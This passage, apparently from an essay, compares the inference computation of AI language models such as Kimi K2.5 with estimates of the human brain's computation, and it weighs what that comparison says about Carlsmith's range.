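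Astral Codex Ten describes AI systems that were close to handling tasks that take a person a whole day, and the strongest models now often finish software tasks of that length or longer. Wherever a model like Kimi K2.5 does a task as well as a person, 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s is enough for that task. This is direct evidence against Stiefel and Coggan's premise that equal performance requires equal computation, at least for work of this kind. It also supports Carlsmith's view that his range is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the computation the tasks require.

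It is much weaker evidence about the brain itself. While a person writes a program, the brain is also processing vision, keeping the body upright and forming memories that last for years. A language model does little of this, and it learned from far more text than any person could read. It may need so little computation to run partly because its training used so much, whereas a brain has to learn and work at the same time with the same cells.

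The companies that make the strongest models don't publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for them. A model with ten times as many active parameters, generating text at the same speed, would need 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is still near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.
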